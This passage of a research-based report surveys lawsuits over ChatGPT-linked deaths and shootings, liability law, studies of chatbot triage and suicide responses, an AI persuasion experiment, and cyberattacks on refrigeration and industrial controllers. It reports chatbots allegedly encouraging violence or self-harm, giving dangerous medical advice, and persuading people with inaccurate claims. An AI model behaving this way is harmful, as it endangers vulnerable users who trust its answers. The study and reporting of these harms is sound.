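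In December 2025, Adams's estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in a California state court over her killing, and Soelberg's estate sued OpenAI in a federal court over his suicide. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the federal suit because the state suit covered the same events. He refused in April 2026. According to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, he reasoned that ChatGPT might have encouraged violence towards others without encouraging self-harm, or the reverse, so the cause of each death had to be examined separately. He didn't decide whether ChatGPT caused either death. The state suit is now in the coordinated proceeding.

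Soelberg's estate claims that the deaths would not have happened "but for" his relationship with ChatGPT, although its lawyers also say he was "more than ready to believe" in the delusional world and acknowledge that he had struggled with alcohol. A jury might conclude that ChatGPT worsened an existing illness, or that it led him to focus his delusions on his mother. If he targeted her only because of ChatGPT's answers, the claim over her death would be stronger than the claim over his. OpenAI's argument in the Raine case that the user broke its terms of service would also be harder to make here, because Adams wasn't using ChatGPT.

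Some suits concern two mass shootings. On 10 February 2026 a teenager killed eight people and wounded 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had earlier flagged her account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to a suit that Michigan Public (2026) covered. About a dozen employees suggested reporting her to the police, but the company's leaders decided that her messages didn't meet their criteria, McHugh writes. The victims' families filed seven suits in a federal court in San Francisco, partly over that decision. Reporting her might have prevented the shooting even if nothing ChatGPT wrote had influenced her. In November 2026 OpenAI told the court that it doesn't have a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities about a credible threat (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*).

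A gunman killed two people at Florida State University in 2025. The victims' families and some survivors say that ChatGPT helped the accused man, Phoenix Ikner, or failed to recognise the threat. OpenAI replied in October 2026 that it isn't liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The families amended their claims, and on 25 November OpenAI was again asking the court to dismiss them (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

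Some allegations are much weaker. James Gates, who survived, says ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. North Carolina prosecutors charged her with attempted murder but dropped the case in April 2026 for lack of evidence, according to Hindustan Times. Gates sued OpenAI that October. Counting every lawsuit as a confirmed injury would include cases like his.

### Product, service or speech

A family's chance of winning depends partly on how the law classifies a chatbot. Under strict product liability, a manufacturer has to pay for injuries from a defective product even if nobody was careless. In a negligence claim, the family has to prove that the company owed the user a duty of care and failed to meet it. Strict liability is usually easier to prove, which is why the companies argue that a chatbot isn't a product, or that its answers are protected speech.

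Older rulings about books and games favour the companies. In 1988 two people needed liver transplants after picking and eating mushrooms that an encyclopedia had wrongly identified as safe. They sued the publisher and lost. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, by the American free-speech group FIRE, explains that the court considered a book's paper and print a product, but not the ideas in it. Courts used similar reasoning to reject a mother's claim that the game Dungeons & Dragons had led to her son's suicide. FIRE warns that liability for every harmful answer would push AI companies to close off whole subjects, because they can't check each answer before a user sees it.

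The mushroom case also shows that a company's victory in court does not prove its product was harmless. The foragers lost, but hardly anyone would doubt that following the book made them ill. If a judge rules that ChatGPT's answers are speech, a suit could likewise end without a decision on whether the answers contributed to a death.

Edelson calls the free-speech defence "really weak", because people can be held responsible for encouraging a suicide. McHugh gives the example of Michelle Carter, whom a Massachusetts court sentenced to 15 months in prison in 2017 after she urged her boyfriend to kill himself. McHugh also points out that a chatbot, unlike a book, adapts to its reader. The comparison with Carter has a weakness, though, because a chatbot may lack intent. Adam Kunz, a former lawyer who studies cults, told McHugh that coercion in law requires intent, and that he doesn't think AI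 can have it yet.

The most important ruling so far came in Garcia's case in May 2025. According to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), the judge treated Character.AI's chatbot as a product because Garcia's allegations concerned specific design features. The judge also said she wasn't prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech, though the company could assert its users' right to receive speech. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the product question as still open. Both descriptions are defensible because the judge was only deciding whether the suit could go ahead, and at that stage American courts assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true. The case settled before Garcia had to prove them, and judges in California don't have to follow the ruling.

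California courts will probably answer most of the remaining questions. A San Francisco court initially coordinated 12 suits against OpenAI. Five of the first eight were over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported that there were 33 suits by 1 December 2026, and that Judge Ethan Schulman had not yet decided whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. The families say the defects are design choices, such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety. At a hearing in July, their lawyers said the number of suits could reach 50 or more, and Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, expected the litigation to take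 years.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states sued on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix write that the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about the safety of its products. A state can usually win a case about misleading claims without proving that the claims killed a particular person, so these suits could cost OpenAI a great deal of money without establishing what caused each death.

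### Uncounted cases and missing comparisons

McHugh cites a public database that lists 19 deaths connected to AI use from January 2025 to July 2026. Chatbots could have contributed to many more deaths, because a death reaches the list only if somebody finds the conversation, suspects that it mattered and makes it public. Adam Raine's parents discovered his messages after he died, and Mathias Habib's family waited three months for information while the police examined his devices. If a man takes a fatal dose on a chatbot's advice and nobody unlocks his phone, the death certificate will record only an overdose.

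The list could also include deaths that would have happened anyway. Hindustan Times cites a figure of 900 million ChatGPT users. The world's suicide rate is roughly nine per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, about 81,000 ChatGPT users would die by suicide each year, or more than 1,500 a week, even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. Many of them would leave conversations behind, and some would have written about their despair. Finding such a conversation after a suicide is therefore weak evidence on its own that the chatbot contributed to the death. What the chatbot wrote is better evidence, especially if it discouraged the person from getting help.

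Bromide poisoning is now so rare that a single case can reveal a new danger. One man ate sodium bromide for three months after asking ChatGPT about chloride. Hardly anyone eats sodium bromide, so coincidence is an unlikely explanation, even though the conversation is missing. A single case can't reveal a danger as easily for suicide, or for overdoses among people who already take drugs, because these are more common.

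Lawsuits also leave out everyone a chatbot helped. If ChatGPT persuades a teenager to talk to her mother, she has no reason to sue and no reporter is likely to hear of it. The 19 deaths therefore don't show whether chatbots cause more suicides than they prevent. A court also can't observe what would have happened to Adam Raine without ChatGPT. The closest substitute is to compare many people who get a chatbot's advice with similar people who don't.

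## Experiments and population figures on the effects of chatbot advice

Researchers at Oxford have made that kind of comparison for medical symptoms, although their volunteers were pretending to be ill. Many people now ask a chatbot before they ask a doctor. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a survey by KFF, an American health research group, in which 41% of people who get health information from AI said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. It also cites a study of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, in which nearly one in five concerned the user's own symptoms or condition. Questions about symptoms became more common in the evening and at night, when most doctors' surgeries are closed.

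### Judging symptoms with a chatbot's help

Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each one or two of ten invented medical cases. The volunteers had to name the conditions they suspected and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the best course for each case, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to join a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

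The models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when the researchers gave them the cases directly. Volunteers who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group did better. The groups didn't differ significantly in choosing what to do. About 43% of all those choices were right, and every group tended to underestimate the urgency.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations. When they didn't, it was often because the volunteer had left something out. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. Many volunteers who did see the right condition didn't put it in their answer. The models' advice was also inconsistent. Two volunteers described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain) in nearly the same words,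 but one got the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

The chatbots didn't measurably improve or worsen people's decisions compared with a search engine. With 600 answers in each group, though, the trial could easily have missed a difference of five or six percentage points, which would affect many people across a whole country. All three models date from 2024 and are well behind the ones people use now, but a better model might not fix the problem unless it is also better at asking for information the user has left out.

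Researchers have mostly tested newer models on written case descriptions, without human users. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested the health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. They collected 960 responses. In 52% of those about clear emergencies, the tool recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to hospital at once. *CARE-Bench* cites this figure as evidence that the tool is poorly calibrated. But the figure comes from 64 responses about just two illnesses, a severe asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The tool made no such errors in another 128 responses about stroke, meningitis and two other textbook emergencies. Including these lowers the error rate to 17%. The rate depends on which emergencies the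 testers pick, so neither number is a good estimate of how often real users get dangerous advice.

*Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a review from October 2026, found no study that reported a serious injury or death attributable to AI tools that sort patients by urgency, though the tools rated between 2% and 17.2% of cases as less urgent than they were. These error rates came from three studies with only 1,584 assessments in total. Even if the researchers had looked carefully for serious harm and found none, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 530.

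### Answers to people at risk of suicide

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 112 psychiatric cases. The models underestimated the urgency of 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), each time by suggesting an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. All of their other mistakes were over-cautious. These results probably overstate how well the models would do in real use, because each case was a single message, typically more than 500 words long, that contained every relevant fact. Bean's volunteers often left out necessary details at first, and someone in a crisis may do the same.

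An irrelevant detail can also change a chatbot's response. ChatGPT Health has a banner that directs people to a crisis line. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when Ramaswamy and colleagues described a 27-year-old man with suicidal thoughts, but in none after they added his normal blood test results.

Where people use a model also matters. Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 30,000 answers to suicide-related questions in March 2026 for *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*. They tested GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Scout through both the consumer apps and the APIs that software developers use to build their own products.

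| Clinicians' rating of the question | Direct answers, consumer apps | Direct answers, developer access |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | 48.4% | 80.1% |
| Very high risk | 4.6% | 24.8% |

Direct answers aren't always harmful, and about two-thirds of those in these two categories also referred the user to a crisis line or a professional. A flat refusal can also do harm if it leaves a desperate person with no other source of help. Still, a teenager who talks to a video game character might get the developer version of a model without the consumer app's protections, unless the game's makers have added their own.

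All of these tests used single messages, whereas Adam Raine's conversations with ChatGPT went on for months. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that its latest models behaved as intended over 95% of the time in long conversations chosen because they were likely to go wrong. On a separate test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, an updated GPT-5 scored 91%, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI graded its models against its own standard, and the clinicians it consulted agreed with one another about whether a response was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time.

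Newer models don't always do better. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) found that 12% of GPT-5's responses on a self-harm and suicide test were harmful, compared with 44% for GPT-5.1 and 29% for GPT-5.2. A therapy chatbot called Ash scored 0.4% on the same test. The comparison with Ash deserves some suspicion because it promotes a commercial product, but a bias towards Ash wouldn't obviously explain why GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5.

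The most recent results concern teenagers. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026, and the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* compares the chatbot's responses to more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. Afterwards, ChatGPT failed to refer the user to help in more than one in four cases where the testers thought it should have. The testers also used more than a dozen new accounts, linked to a parent's, to discuss suicidal thoughts, self-harm or eating disorders, and no parent got an alert. OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to start working after a parent links an account, so much of the testing may have been too early, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*. The testers said that some of the accounts had been linked for long enough.

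### Chatbots that treat depression

Trials of therapy chatbots have measured what happened to their users, which tests of responses can't do. Most of these chatbots use cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful patterns of thinking and behaviour. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* pooled ten studies with 1,301 participants. On average, chatbot users ended up 0.4 standard deviations less depressed than the comparison groups. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average chatbot user was less depressed than about 66% of the comparison group. Eight studies also measured anxiety, and the pooled effect was almost exactly zero.

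An effect of that size is worthwhile, but its cause is less certain. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* describes the first randomised trial of a mental health chatbot, in which students used Woebot for two weeks while a comparison group received only information. Depression scores fell further in the Woebot group. Some of the benefit may have come from having a daily activity and expecting it to help.

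These trials are also far too small and short to measure deaths. *The Digital Mirror* describes one with 210 patients and a month of treatment. At the world's average suicide rate, about 0.01 suicides would be expected in a month among all 1,301 people in the pooled depression studies. Even at 100 times that rate, the expected number would be about one. Less depression presumably means fewer suicides, but a chatbot could improve most people's mood and still be dangerous for a few.

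The people in these trials also mostly used programs built for treatment, so the results provide little evidence about how confiding in a general-purpose chatbot like ChatGPT affects people.

### Persuading people to act

Dangerous advice from a chatbot causes harm only if the user acts on it. No ethical experiment could test whether a chatbot can persuade people to harm themselves, but Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested whether one could persuade them to give away money. They gave each participant a £1 bonus and a text conversation with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. Participants could then donate any part of the bonus to that charity. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude increased it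 by 21.3 pence, compared with a control group that had chatted about something unrelated.

The paper's other experiments, which were about political opinions, suggest why AI was more persuasive. The models, which included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the AI to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than coached champion debaters. False claims seemed to persuade people about as well as true ones. Participants whose partner made more inaccurate claims were barely more likely to think that the partner had lied or made things up, which is worrying for anyone who relies on a chatbot for medical advice.

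In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again and found that AI's effect on political opinions had shrunk from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 after a median of ten months. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither Claude nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision.

Because it had a control group, this experiment is much better evidence than the Halloween parade story that a program's text can change what people do. But giving part of an unexpected pound to a famous children's charity costs very little, and it's hard to say how well Claude could persuade people to do something painful, illegal or frightening. The researchers had also told Claude to persuade people, which the makers of an ordinary health chatbot presumably don't do. The fading of the effect would matter to a political campaign, which needs it to last until polling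 day, but it is only partly reassuring about health chatbots, because following bad advice about medicines once may be enough to cause harm.

### How many users show signs of suicidal planning

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". It warned that the estimate might change materially as its methods improved. In August 2026 NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* applied the figure to 900 million users and got 1.35 million people a week. OpenAI has since announced a billion weekly users, which would raise the number to 1.5 million. That billion covers users of all the company's products, although most of them use ChatGPT, according to CTV News.

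The estimate is sensitive to false alarms, as OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote. If the true share were only 0.05%, or 500,000 people out of a billion, software that caught 90% of them would correctly flag 450,000. If it also wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 of the other users, it would add about a million people by mistake, and the share would look like nearly 0.15%, three times the true figure. OpenAI may have corrected for this, and software that misses veiled messages would make the estimate too low. The figure is a rough count of conversations that look alarming, and it doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT has made suicidal or how many it has helped.

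### The deaths to expect if chatbots had no effect

The world's suicide rate is roughly nine per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, about 90,000 of a billion ChatGPT users would die by suicide each year, or 1,730 a week, even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. If all 1,730 were among the 1.5 million users who had alarming conversations that week, about one in 867 of those users would have died.

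In the United States, about 49,000 people died by suicide in 2023, according to Cantor and colleagues. NPR reports that over half of surveyed American adults have used chatbots like ChatGPT. If people who die by suicide are as likely as anyone else to have used a chatbot, roughly 25,000 of those who die each year, or nearly 70 a day, have used one.

Lawsuits and lists of deaths leave out the people a chatbot helped, and there could be enough of them that the chatbot reduces suicides overall. Suppose there would be 90,000 suicides a year among ChatGPT's users without the chatbot. If it contributed to 1,000 more and prevented none, the total would be 91,000. If it contributed to the same 1,000 but prevented 3,000 others, the total would be 88,000. Lawyers and reporters could find the same 1,000 cases either way.

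Counting every suicide among ChatGPT's users and comparing the total with 90,000 could not reveal an effect of several thousand deaths in either direction, because nobody knows the right number to compare it with. ChatGPT's users differ from the world's population in age, country and income, and they may differ in loneliness. If their underlying rate were eight or ten per 100,000 instead of nine, the expected number would be 80,000 or 100,000. Chance matters much less, since it would move the count by only about 300.

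### A study that could measure the effect on deaths

Random assignment solves this problem because it makes the two groups alike at the start. But to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% change in suicides, researchers would need to follow about 17 million people in each group for a year. If the change were a reduction, one group would have about 1,530 suicides and the other about 1,380. Chance typically produces a difference of about 54 between groups of this size, so a difference of 150 would stand out.

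OpenAI is one of the few organisations that could run a trial of 34 million people, since that is less than 4% of its users. In May 2026 it began to introduce an optional feature that can alert a friend or relative chosen by the user (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026). If a company offered such a feature to randomly chosen users before offering it to everyone, independent researchers could match accounts to death records and compare suicides between those users and the rest. The privacy problems would be serious, and the trial would need to be even larger if few people switched the feature on.

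A trial like that would compare two versions of a chatbot. To find the net effect of having one at all, researchers would need a group that goes without. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison on a tiny scale, randomly assigning 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or neither. Researchers can't stop millions of people from using a free product, but they could encourage some people to use it, such as by offering a free subscription. If the encouragement raised the share of people using a chatbot by only 20 percentage points, the difference between the groups would shrink to a fifth, and the trial would need 25 times as many people, or more than 400 million in each group.

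A natural experiment, which compares people affected by an unplanned event with similar people who were not, is more realistic. A government might block a popular chatbot in some regions, or a company might release it there at different times for reasons unrelated to mental health. Researchers could then check whether suicides changed only in the affected regions. In the United States, a 10% change in suicides among the half of adults who have used chatbots would mean about 2,450 deaths a year, roughly 5% of the national total. That is far too big to be chance, but a recession or a change in the drug supply could cause a change as large, so researchers need the unaffected regions for comparison. They should count deaths from every cause as well as suicides, since bad advice about chest pain can kill people and good advice can save them.

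## Attacks and faults in which software damaged machines or people

Unlike a chatbot, software that runs a machine can do damage without persuading anybody. In October 2026 hackers overheated refrigerators and freezers at hundreds of French shops in a single night. They ruined the food and started at least 15 fires, but apparently nobody died. Faulty software in a radiation therapy machine and an airliner has killed hundreds of people without an attacker.

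### How a controller works

A supermarket freezer has a sensor that measures the temperature and a controller, a small computer that compares the measurement with the target temperature, or set point. If the set point is −20 degrees Celsius and the sensor reads −18, the controller starts the compressor, which pumps heat out of the freezer. When the reading falls to −21, the controller stops the compressor. The compressor is an actuator, a part that does physical work in response to a controller's signal. Valves, pumps and heaters are also actuators.

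The controller accepts any set point unless its makers gave it limits. If someone changes the set point to 50, a freezer at −20 is 70 degrees too cold, so the controller leaves the compressor off. That alone would only let the freezer warm to the temperature of the shop. But many freezers also contain heaters, which normally run for a few minutes at a time to melt ice off the cooling coils. If the heaters keep running, the freezer can get much hotter than the shop, and eventually something may catch fire. In other equipment, a rotor that spins too fast can break apart, and a tank overflows if its pump doesn't stop.

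An alarm alerts a person when a measurement is outside the normal range. It is useless if nobody responds, and if it runs on the same computer as the controller, an attacker who takes over that computer can switch off the alarm. An independent safety system has its own sensor and means of stopping the machine, so the controller can't override it.

A safety system prevents only the accidents its designers had in mind. Many hot-water tanks, for example, have a valve that opens by itself if the pressure or temperature gets too high, to stop the tank exploding. No command could hold that valve shut, but it wouldn't save the child described earlier, because water at 75 degrees isn't hot enough to open it.

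### The refrigeration attacks of October and November 2026

The French attack began on the night of 11 October. French spy and cyber agencies counted 700 affected commercial sites, mostly supermarkets but also butchers, a slaughterhouse and food factories (The Straits Times, *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks*). France has about 10,000 supermarkets, so the hackers reached at most 7% of them. Temperatures rose to 50 degrees for about six hours (The Korea Times, *France blames Iran for last month's cyberattack on supermarket fridges*, 2026). The same hackers also targeted several small hydroelectric plants, with what the French cyber agency called "moderate effects" (MTPR, *France accuses Iran of cyber 'sabotage' in fridge attacks*, 2026).

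Reports differ on the cost. The Korea Times says a single chain, Intermarché, lost tens of millions of euros in one day, but ITPro's *French fridges hacked in country-wide supermarket attack* quotes Intermarché's chief executive giving that figure for the whole country. The national figure seems plausible because 30 million euros spread over 700 sites would be about 43,000 euros each, and a Belgian butcher whose shop hackers attacked in November lost about 15,000 euros' worth of meat.

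The fires were the greatest danger to people. The French agencies counted at least 15, and Cybernews' *France points the finger at Iran over fridge attacks* reports about 20, so roughly one site in 40 burned. Most of the shops would have been closed at that hour. The manager of an Intermarché near Bordeaux thought the attack there had started at about 11 p.m., but nobody noticed until a delivery driver found the stock room flooded at 4 a.m. The cold room had reached 50 degrees and set off the sprinklers. According to Outlook India's *Shahid Kaveh*, the hackers had disabled automated alerts, which may explain why some shops were so slow to notice. The sprinklers near Bordeaux still worked because they responded to heat.

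Hackers didn't need much skill to get in, because many of the controllers were old, no longer received security updates and had weak passwords. Manufacturers had designed the controllers for a technician standing in the shop, but retailers later connected many of them to the internet so that staff could monitor temperatures and fix faults remotely. Infosecurity Magazine's *French Supermarket Cyber-Attack Impacts More Refrigeration Controllers* explains that European law requires shops to keep timed temperature records and to have an alarm for abnormal warming. Retailers had therefore connected their fridges partly to keep food safe.

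On 2 November hackers attacked more than 100 other establishments across Europe. The Swedish chain ICA had trouble at 23 stores, eight of which had to throw food away, according to TechCentral.ie's *European authorities probe ongoing attacks targeting grocery refrigerators*. In Athens, hackers set a butcher's refrigeration unit to 150 degrees. Employees who started work at 4 a.m. noticed the problem, and a technician regained control after two hours. The meat was fine (The Korea Times' *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again.*, 2026), presumably because it never got warm enough to spoil. The Belgian butcher, Luc De Laet, found his fridges set to only 18 degrees, but his meat was ruined (Hindustan Times' *Europe supermarket cyberattacks*).

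The second wave may have been smaller because people had prepared for it. Many retailers had disconnected vulnerable systems after the French attack. Estonia's cyber agency had also warned shops, and when hackers set one store's system to 50 degrees, the company that serviced it reacted quickly enough to prevent serious losses, according to KJZZ's *Health intel-sharing group warns industry in wake of cyberattack* (2026). But different hackers could have carried out the second wave and chosen fewer targets.

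France blamed the October attack on Shahid Kaveh, a cyber unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Iran called the accusations "baseless" (KJZZ's *Iran denies it was behind cyber fridge attacks targeting France*, 2026), and a New York Times reporter wrote that US intelligence agencies had low confidence that Iran was responsible. Two pro-Russian groups claimed the November attacks, but researchers doubted their claims. Nobody asked for a ransom in either wave, so the hackers probably wanted to spoil food and alarm people. They may not have been trying to kill anyone, which makes the absence of deaths less reassuring.

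### The attack on the French blood service

The November hackers also reached three sites where France's national blood service, the French Blood Establishment (EFS), stores plasma. Hospitals give plasma, the liquid part of blood, to patients who are bleeding heavily, and manufacturers use it to make medicines. The hackers got in through a refrigeration equipment supplier, then raised the temperature and defrost settings. A French weekly reported that they had changed the cold stores' set point from −30 degrees to 110 (Gulf News' *Cyberattack targets French blood banks*).

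IBTimes UK's *Hackers Target French Blood Storage Systems, Reportedly Setting Temperatures to 110°C* points out that nobody has established how warm the rooms became. A technician on duty noticed the temperature rising during the night, and alarms went off. Staff secured the plasma or moved it to other sites. La Nación's *Cyberattack hits French blood bank site but no blood products were compromised* quotes the EFS as saying that it had lost no blood products and found no effect on anyone's health. Collection and distribution continued.

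The EFS supplies more than 1,900 hospitals and supports over a million patients a year (The Korea Times' *French blood banks face cyberattack, no blood damaged*, 2026), or about 2,700 a day. Not all of these patients were in danger, because the attack affected three plasma stores and the service had other places to keep its stock. If the plasma had spoiled, hospitals would probably have received supplies from elsewhere, though some might have arrived late. Patients would have been in much greater danger if hackers had ruined the stock at most sites at once, because there would have been nowhere to get replacements.

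The blood service had working alarms and somebody awake to respond, while many shops apparently lacked one or the other. Errol Weiss, security chief of Health-ISAC, a group that shares warnings among healthcare organisations, recommends adding temperature alarms that are separate from the controller and mechanical cut-offs that software can't override. Controllers could also reject absurd settings, as ITPro's *A freezer should never accept an instruction to heat to 50°C* argues. Limits on settings would probably have prevented many of the losses if hackers couldn't change them too, though a limit that allowed 18 degrees wouldn't have saved De Laet's meat.

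### Whether the hackers used AI

Nobody has published evidence that AI played a part in the refrigeration attacks. Sabin (2026), in *How AI is enabling faster, more dangerous cyber warfare*, found no clear link. Nicole Carignan of the security company Darktrace said the techniques didn't require AI, and Paul Chichester of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said "this wasn't an AI attack".

A technician at another supermarket near Bordeaux saw several settings change every second, faster than a person could type, so the hackers must have automated at least some of the work. An ordinary program that repeats a list of commands could do this. AI might have written such a program or picked the targets without leaving any sign. Tom Hegel, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, said that someone who logs in to an exposed control panel "leaves almost nothing behind". There is therefore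 much stronger evidence that the hackers didn't need AI than that they didn't use it.

Whether a person or an AI agent sends the commands hardly affects whether software can cause physical harm. A freezer controller that accepts a set point of 50 degrees from a person will accept it from an AI agent. The attacks also show that the agent wouldn't need exceptional skill, at least against equipment this poorly protected.

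### Earlier attacks on industrial equipment

Engineers have known for almost 20 years that commands sent to a controller can wreck heavy machinery. The table lists five well-known cases, starting with a planned test. None is known to have killed anyone.

| Case | Physical effect | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora test, United States, 2007 | A diesel generator broke apart | Engineers had planned the damage |
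| Stuxnet, Iran, discovered in 2010 | About 1,000 uranium centrifuges probably failed | Iran replaced them and continued enriching uranium |
| Ukrainian grid, December 2015 | About 225,000 customers lost power | Crews restored it within about six hours |
| Ukrainian grid, December 2016 | About a fifth of Kyiv lost power | Engineers restored it in about an hour |
| Triton, Saudi Arabia, 2017 | A petrochemical plant shut down | The plant had no explosion or release of toxic gas |

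In the Aurora test, engineers at the Idaho National Laboratory attacked a generator weighing about 27 tonnes. A generator has to turn in step with the grid before it can safely connect. The engineers reprogrammed a protective device so that it repeatedly connected the generator out of step, and each time the grid wrenched the shaft back into line. Parts flew off and the generator began to smoke. The test destroyed the generator in about three minutes, including pauses to check the damage. It showed that a safety device can be dangerous if outsiders can reprogram it.

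Stuxnet made centrifuges in Iran spin at damaging speeds while it showed operators recordings of normal readings, so they had no reason to stop the machines. *The AI cyber threat is already here* (Wilson, 2026) attributes the attack to the United States and Israel and describes years of preparation, including testing on a physical replica of the centrifuge systems. Few organisations could do that much preparation, and the attackers used it to break equipment rather than injure people.

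In Ukraine in 2015, hackers took control of the screens that grid operators used and opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations. They also damaged the companies' computers, so crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. Ukraine recovered quickly partly because people could run its old equipment without computers, and a more automated grid might have taken longer to recover.

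The attack on Kyiv a year later used software that could send commands to the breakers itself. Joe Slowik of the security company Dragos argued in 2019 that the hackers had also tried to disable devices that protect power lines and transformers from dangerous currents. If he is right, the hackers hoped engineers would damage the equipment when they turned the power back on. That part of the attack failed, so the one-hour outage might understate the damage the hackers intended.

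The Triton attack came closest to removing the protection that keeps workers alive. Hackers got into a Saudi petrochemical plant's independent safety system, which was meant to shut the plant down if pressures or temperatures became dangerous. A mistake in their software caused the safety system to shut the plant down twice, in June and August 2017, and engineers found the malicious software only after the second shutdown. The workers were protected partly by luck and partly by the safety system's design, which stops the plant when the system itself fails. Nobody has proved what the hackers intended, but they may have wanted to disable the safety system and then cause an accident, or to be ready to do so later.

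### Attacks on water and energy systems in 2025 and 2026

In late December 2025, during severe winter weather, hackers attacked more than 30 small renewable energy sites in Poland at once and cut off communications and remote control at several of them. Electricity and heat kept flowing, according to Digital Watch's *CERT Polska reports coordinated cyber sabotage targeting Poland’s energy infrastructure*. The sites could keep producing power for a while without remote control. The hackers also attacked a large plant that produces both heat and electricity, according to CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*.

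The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure*, published by US agencies in April 2026, describes attacks on programmable logic controllers, the rugged computers that run equipment such as pumps and valves. The attacks affected local government, energy and water systems (SecurityWeek), and some drinking-water and wastewater systems had disruptions, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (2026). Separate attacks changed the readings of gauges on storage tanks (*CISA, Partners Release Fact Sheet on Securing Automatic Tank Gauge Systems*). A false reading can be as dangerous as a changed control setting, because a person who trusts the reading may do the wrong thing.

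The water attacks got worse in July. *FBI warns of cyberattacks targeting US water systems after incidents in Minnesota* (Turan, 2026) reported disruptions in at least seven states, including an attack on more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. Hackers locked operators out of their controllers, some systems lost pressure, and some places flooded. The US cybersecurity agency CISA said hackers targeted more than 100 water systems in July (TechRadar, *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*). Some utilities told customers to boil their water, and some had to run their equipment by hand for a sustained period.

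Low pressure can let dirty water seep into pipes, so utilities issue boil-water notices. A notice prevents illness only if people hear about it and follow it. The agencies linked no deaths to the attacks, but they were warning utilities to protect their equipment, not looking for excess deaths.

### Software faults that killed people

Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine used to treat cancer patients in the United States and Canada, gave six people massive overdoses, some around 100 times the intended dose. Three died from their injuries. The machine could treat patients directly with a weak electron beam or use a much stronger beam to produce X-rays, which required a metal target and other equipment in the beam's path. In two of the accidents, the operator corrected an entry on the screen so quickly that part of the software missed the change, and the machine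 fired the strong beam with the wrong equipment in place.

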